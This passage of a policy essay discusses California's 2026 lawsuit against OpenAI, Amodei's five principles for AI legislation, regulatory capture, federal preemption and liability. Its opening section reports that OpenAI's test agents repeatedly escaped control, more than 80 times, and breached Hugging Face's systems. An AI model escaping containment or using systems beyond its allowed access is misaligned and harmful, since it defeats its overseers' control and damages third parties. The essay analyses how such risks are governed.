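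### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, in a case about the company's safety promises. He already had influence over OpenAI through the memorandum that governs its restructuring, but the lawsuit relies on general state laws.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the law against unfair competition by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. It also alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers many people. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges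 that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public material.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

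Much of the state's account of the attack comes from OpenAI's own reports, so the two sides may disagree more about whether the company's assurances were misleading than about what the agents did. Similar incidents at other companies may show that the problem is difficult, but they don't settle whether OpenAI told the truth about its precautions.

California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. OpenAI reportedly told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000,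 a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion.

### What each side does better

Companies should test their models and stop them when something goes wrong, because they know the models best and can act within seconds. An official who needed a briefing first would take hours or days, which would have been too slow to protect Hugging Face's systems.

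The state can make it harder for a company to abandon its duty to stop a run. A law could require developers to give on-call engineers the authority to stop one, and could forbid managers from punishing engineers who use it, much as Congress protected the Boeing employees who act for the FAA.

Only the state can bind rivals that don't want to join a private agreement. A state limit would also avoid the antitrust problem with such agreements. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

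The state needs penalties large enough to change a company's plans. In the game with two companies, which uses invented numbers, racing always earned 1 more than slowing down, in a market worth 10. If officials caught a racing company half the time, the fine would have to exceed 2 to make racing unprofitable. In a market worth $100 billion, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, which is 20,000 times the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53. Under the June draft of the federal bill, a single violation lasting 90 days would have cost at most $90 million. Bad publicity adds to these losses, but a developer could still treat such fines as a normal expense, so the power to block a release or a training run is much more important than fines.

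Compulsory disclosure has already revealed more than voluntary disclosure did. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to an attorney general who was investigating it. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. But the attorney general alleges that OpenAI withheld the details, so a subpoena after an accident is a poor substitute for a law that lists in advance what a company has to report.

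A company may learn from this lawsuit that its public reports can be used as evidence against it. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and in many cases this protects them from penalties for accidental violations. A law on AI could similarly reduce the penalty for an incident that a company reports promptly and increase it for one that the company hides, but it should not excuse the company from compensating victims.

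The state should also decide who may call themselves an independent auditor. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this idea, explains that the FRONTIER Act would license competing verification organisations and let the government revoke a licence if their work proved unreliable. Competition could produce better methods, but also more lenient auditors if developers choose and pay them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to keep auditors from favoring the companies that hire them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the real figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were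 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced pollution. Measuring pollution is easier than judging a safety case, and there are far fewer qualified AI auditors than pollution auditors. But a state could collect the fees, assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work without understanding every detail of a model.

Only the state has a good claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. A company can estimate the chance that its model will help someone attack a power grid, but the people who would lose their electricity never agreed to its tolerance for that risk. In 1986, the American nuclear regulator set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Nobody can yet measure AI risk precisely enough to apply a goal like this, but legislators could still decide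 whether a one-in-a-hundred yearly risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Developers would then have to explain why they believe their risk is below that limit.

### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei proposed a similar division of labour on 30 November. Amodei wrote that effective legislation should have at least five elements, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes:

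1. Developers would have to assess risks before they release a frontier model, and also when they begin training one or using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outsiders it approves, would test models and audit companies. Officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators with access close to an employee's would work inside each company.
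4. After a large advance, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Models would have to meet safety standards that rise with their abilities, and officials could stop the training or deployment of any model that fell short.

The list assigns most of the technical work to companies and the final decisions to the state. It also covers training and internal use, where present laws are weakest. If Congress had adopted the first principle by the spring of 2026, OpenAI would have had to assess the risks of its prototype even though the company never planned to sell it.

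thezvi supports required risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop a company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that he thinks it takes more seriously. A company's lawyers have good reason to promise as little as possible in a document that the state can enforce. The second principle could correct this only if officials may reject an assessment for being weak, as in Braithwaite's scheme. thezvi also thinks Anthropic should explain how testing and auditing would have real force.

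The waiting period would burden a company more than the other principles would. Suppose a developer finishes a major new model every 110 days. With a 90-day wait, each model could help improve its successors for only 20 days before the next one was ready. With a 60-day wait, it could help for 50. The company could still use older models, as under Anthropic's 14-day rule. An agency would have to decide what counts as a large advance, and a company might divide one big improvement into several small ones to stay below the threshold.

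Some critics think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. His second and fifth principles would still let officials stop a particular model. The bill's supporters don't want that decision to depend on an official judging each model under pressure from a company that has already paid to build it.

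Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, worries instead about abuse by the state. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. An official could block a model to help a rival or punish a political opponent. The law could reduce this danger by requiring written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court. Amodei does ask for a clear procedure, and the export controls and informal pressure that Washington used in 2026 offered even less protection than his proposal would.

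### Will the largest companies write the rules?

Like David Sacks, Le Pogam fears regulatory capture, and he expects the largest companies to write the rules themselves. Economists have worried about this since at least 1971, when George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and design it for their own benefit.

AI companies have taken part in shaping legislation. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The journalist Rebecca Kern said that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism", because similar state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts. Kern expects the industry to put up less resistance to a federal law if it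 is modelled on these state laws.

Companies' participation in lawmaking doesn't prove that they captured the process, since legislators need their knowledge of how training works. It is more useful to look at whom a rule burdens most. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that has just reached California's $500 million threshold, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. The threshold protects small start-ups, but not a medium-sized challenger. A long waiting period, by contrast, slows the leading developers most, because they rely most on their own models for research. Anthropic would therefore be unlikely to invent such a rule just to keep competitors out.

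A rule that the largest companies like becomes more dangerous if nobody can go beyond it, which is why preemption, or whether federal law should override state law, matters so much. If Congress sets a ceiling and gets it wrong, no state can fix the mistake, whereas a federal floor lets states fill the gaps they notice. Amodei wants a floor in most areas. thezvi agrees for frontier safety but would accept more national uniformity on subjects such as deepfakes.

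Technology companies argue that complying with different state laws is costly, particularly for small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group, wants a national standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI". The cost argument is strongest for ordinary products sold by thousands of firms and weaker for frontier safety rules, which cover a few very large companies that could follow the strictest state's law everywhere.

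As another protection against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the industry, and the right to go to court when it failed to act. Such groups can see when officials have become too friendly with a company. For AI, the groups would need cleared experts who could read a safety case without revealing its secrets, and funding that didn't come from the developers.

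### Would liability be enough?

The state could also write few rules and let victims sue. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent that damage, and officials don't have to know what that is. Courts act only when someone claims to have been harmed, so the state spends nothing on supervising careful companies.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained when liability fails to make companies careful enough. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, or it may escape a lawsuit because nobody can prove what happened. Both problems are serious for frontier AI. Suppose an accident would cost society $5 trillion, its yearly chance is 1%, and the company could pay at most $500 billion. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $5 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $20 billion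 on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would be well worth the money to everyone else.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a partial remedy. When an AI causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts could add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the company risked. The Hugging Face breach might be such a case. Punitive damages would make companies pay for dangerous behaviour while they still can, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which even specialists can't do well. Compulsory insurance would also help if insurers could price the risk.

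Lawsuits are also slow. California sued four months after the breach and may wait years for a judgment, by which time OpenAI will have trained several more generations of models.

Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation. Under his proposal, a company that followed every AI law would still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. The combination is sensible because legislators will miss some dangers, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to look for them. Regulation addresses the disasters that no company could pay for. Each also helps the other, since victims can use the records that regulators require, and legislators can learn from trial evidence which rule was missing.
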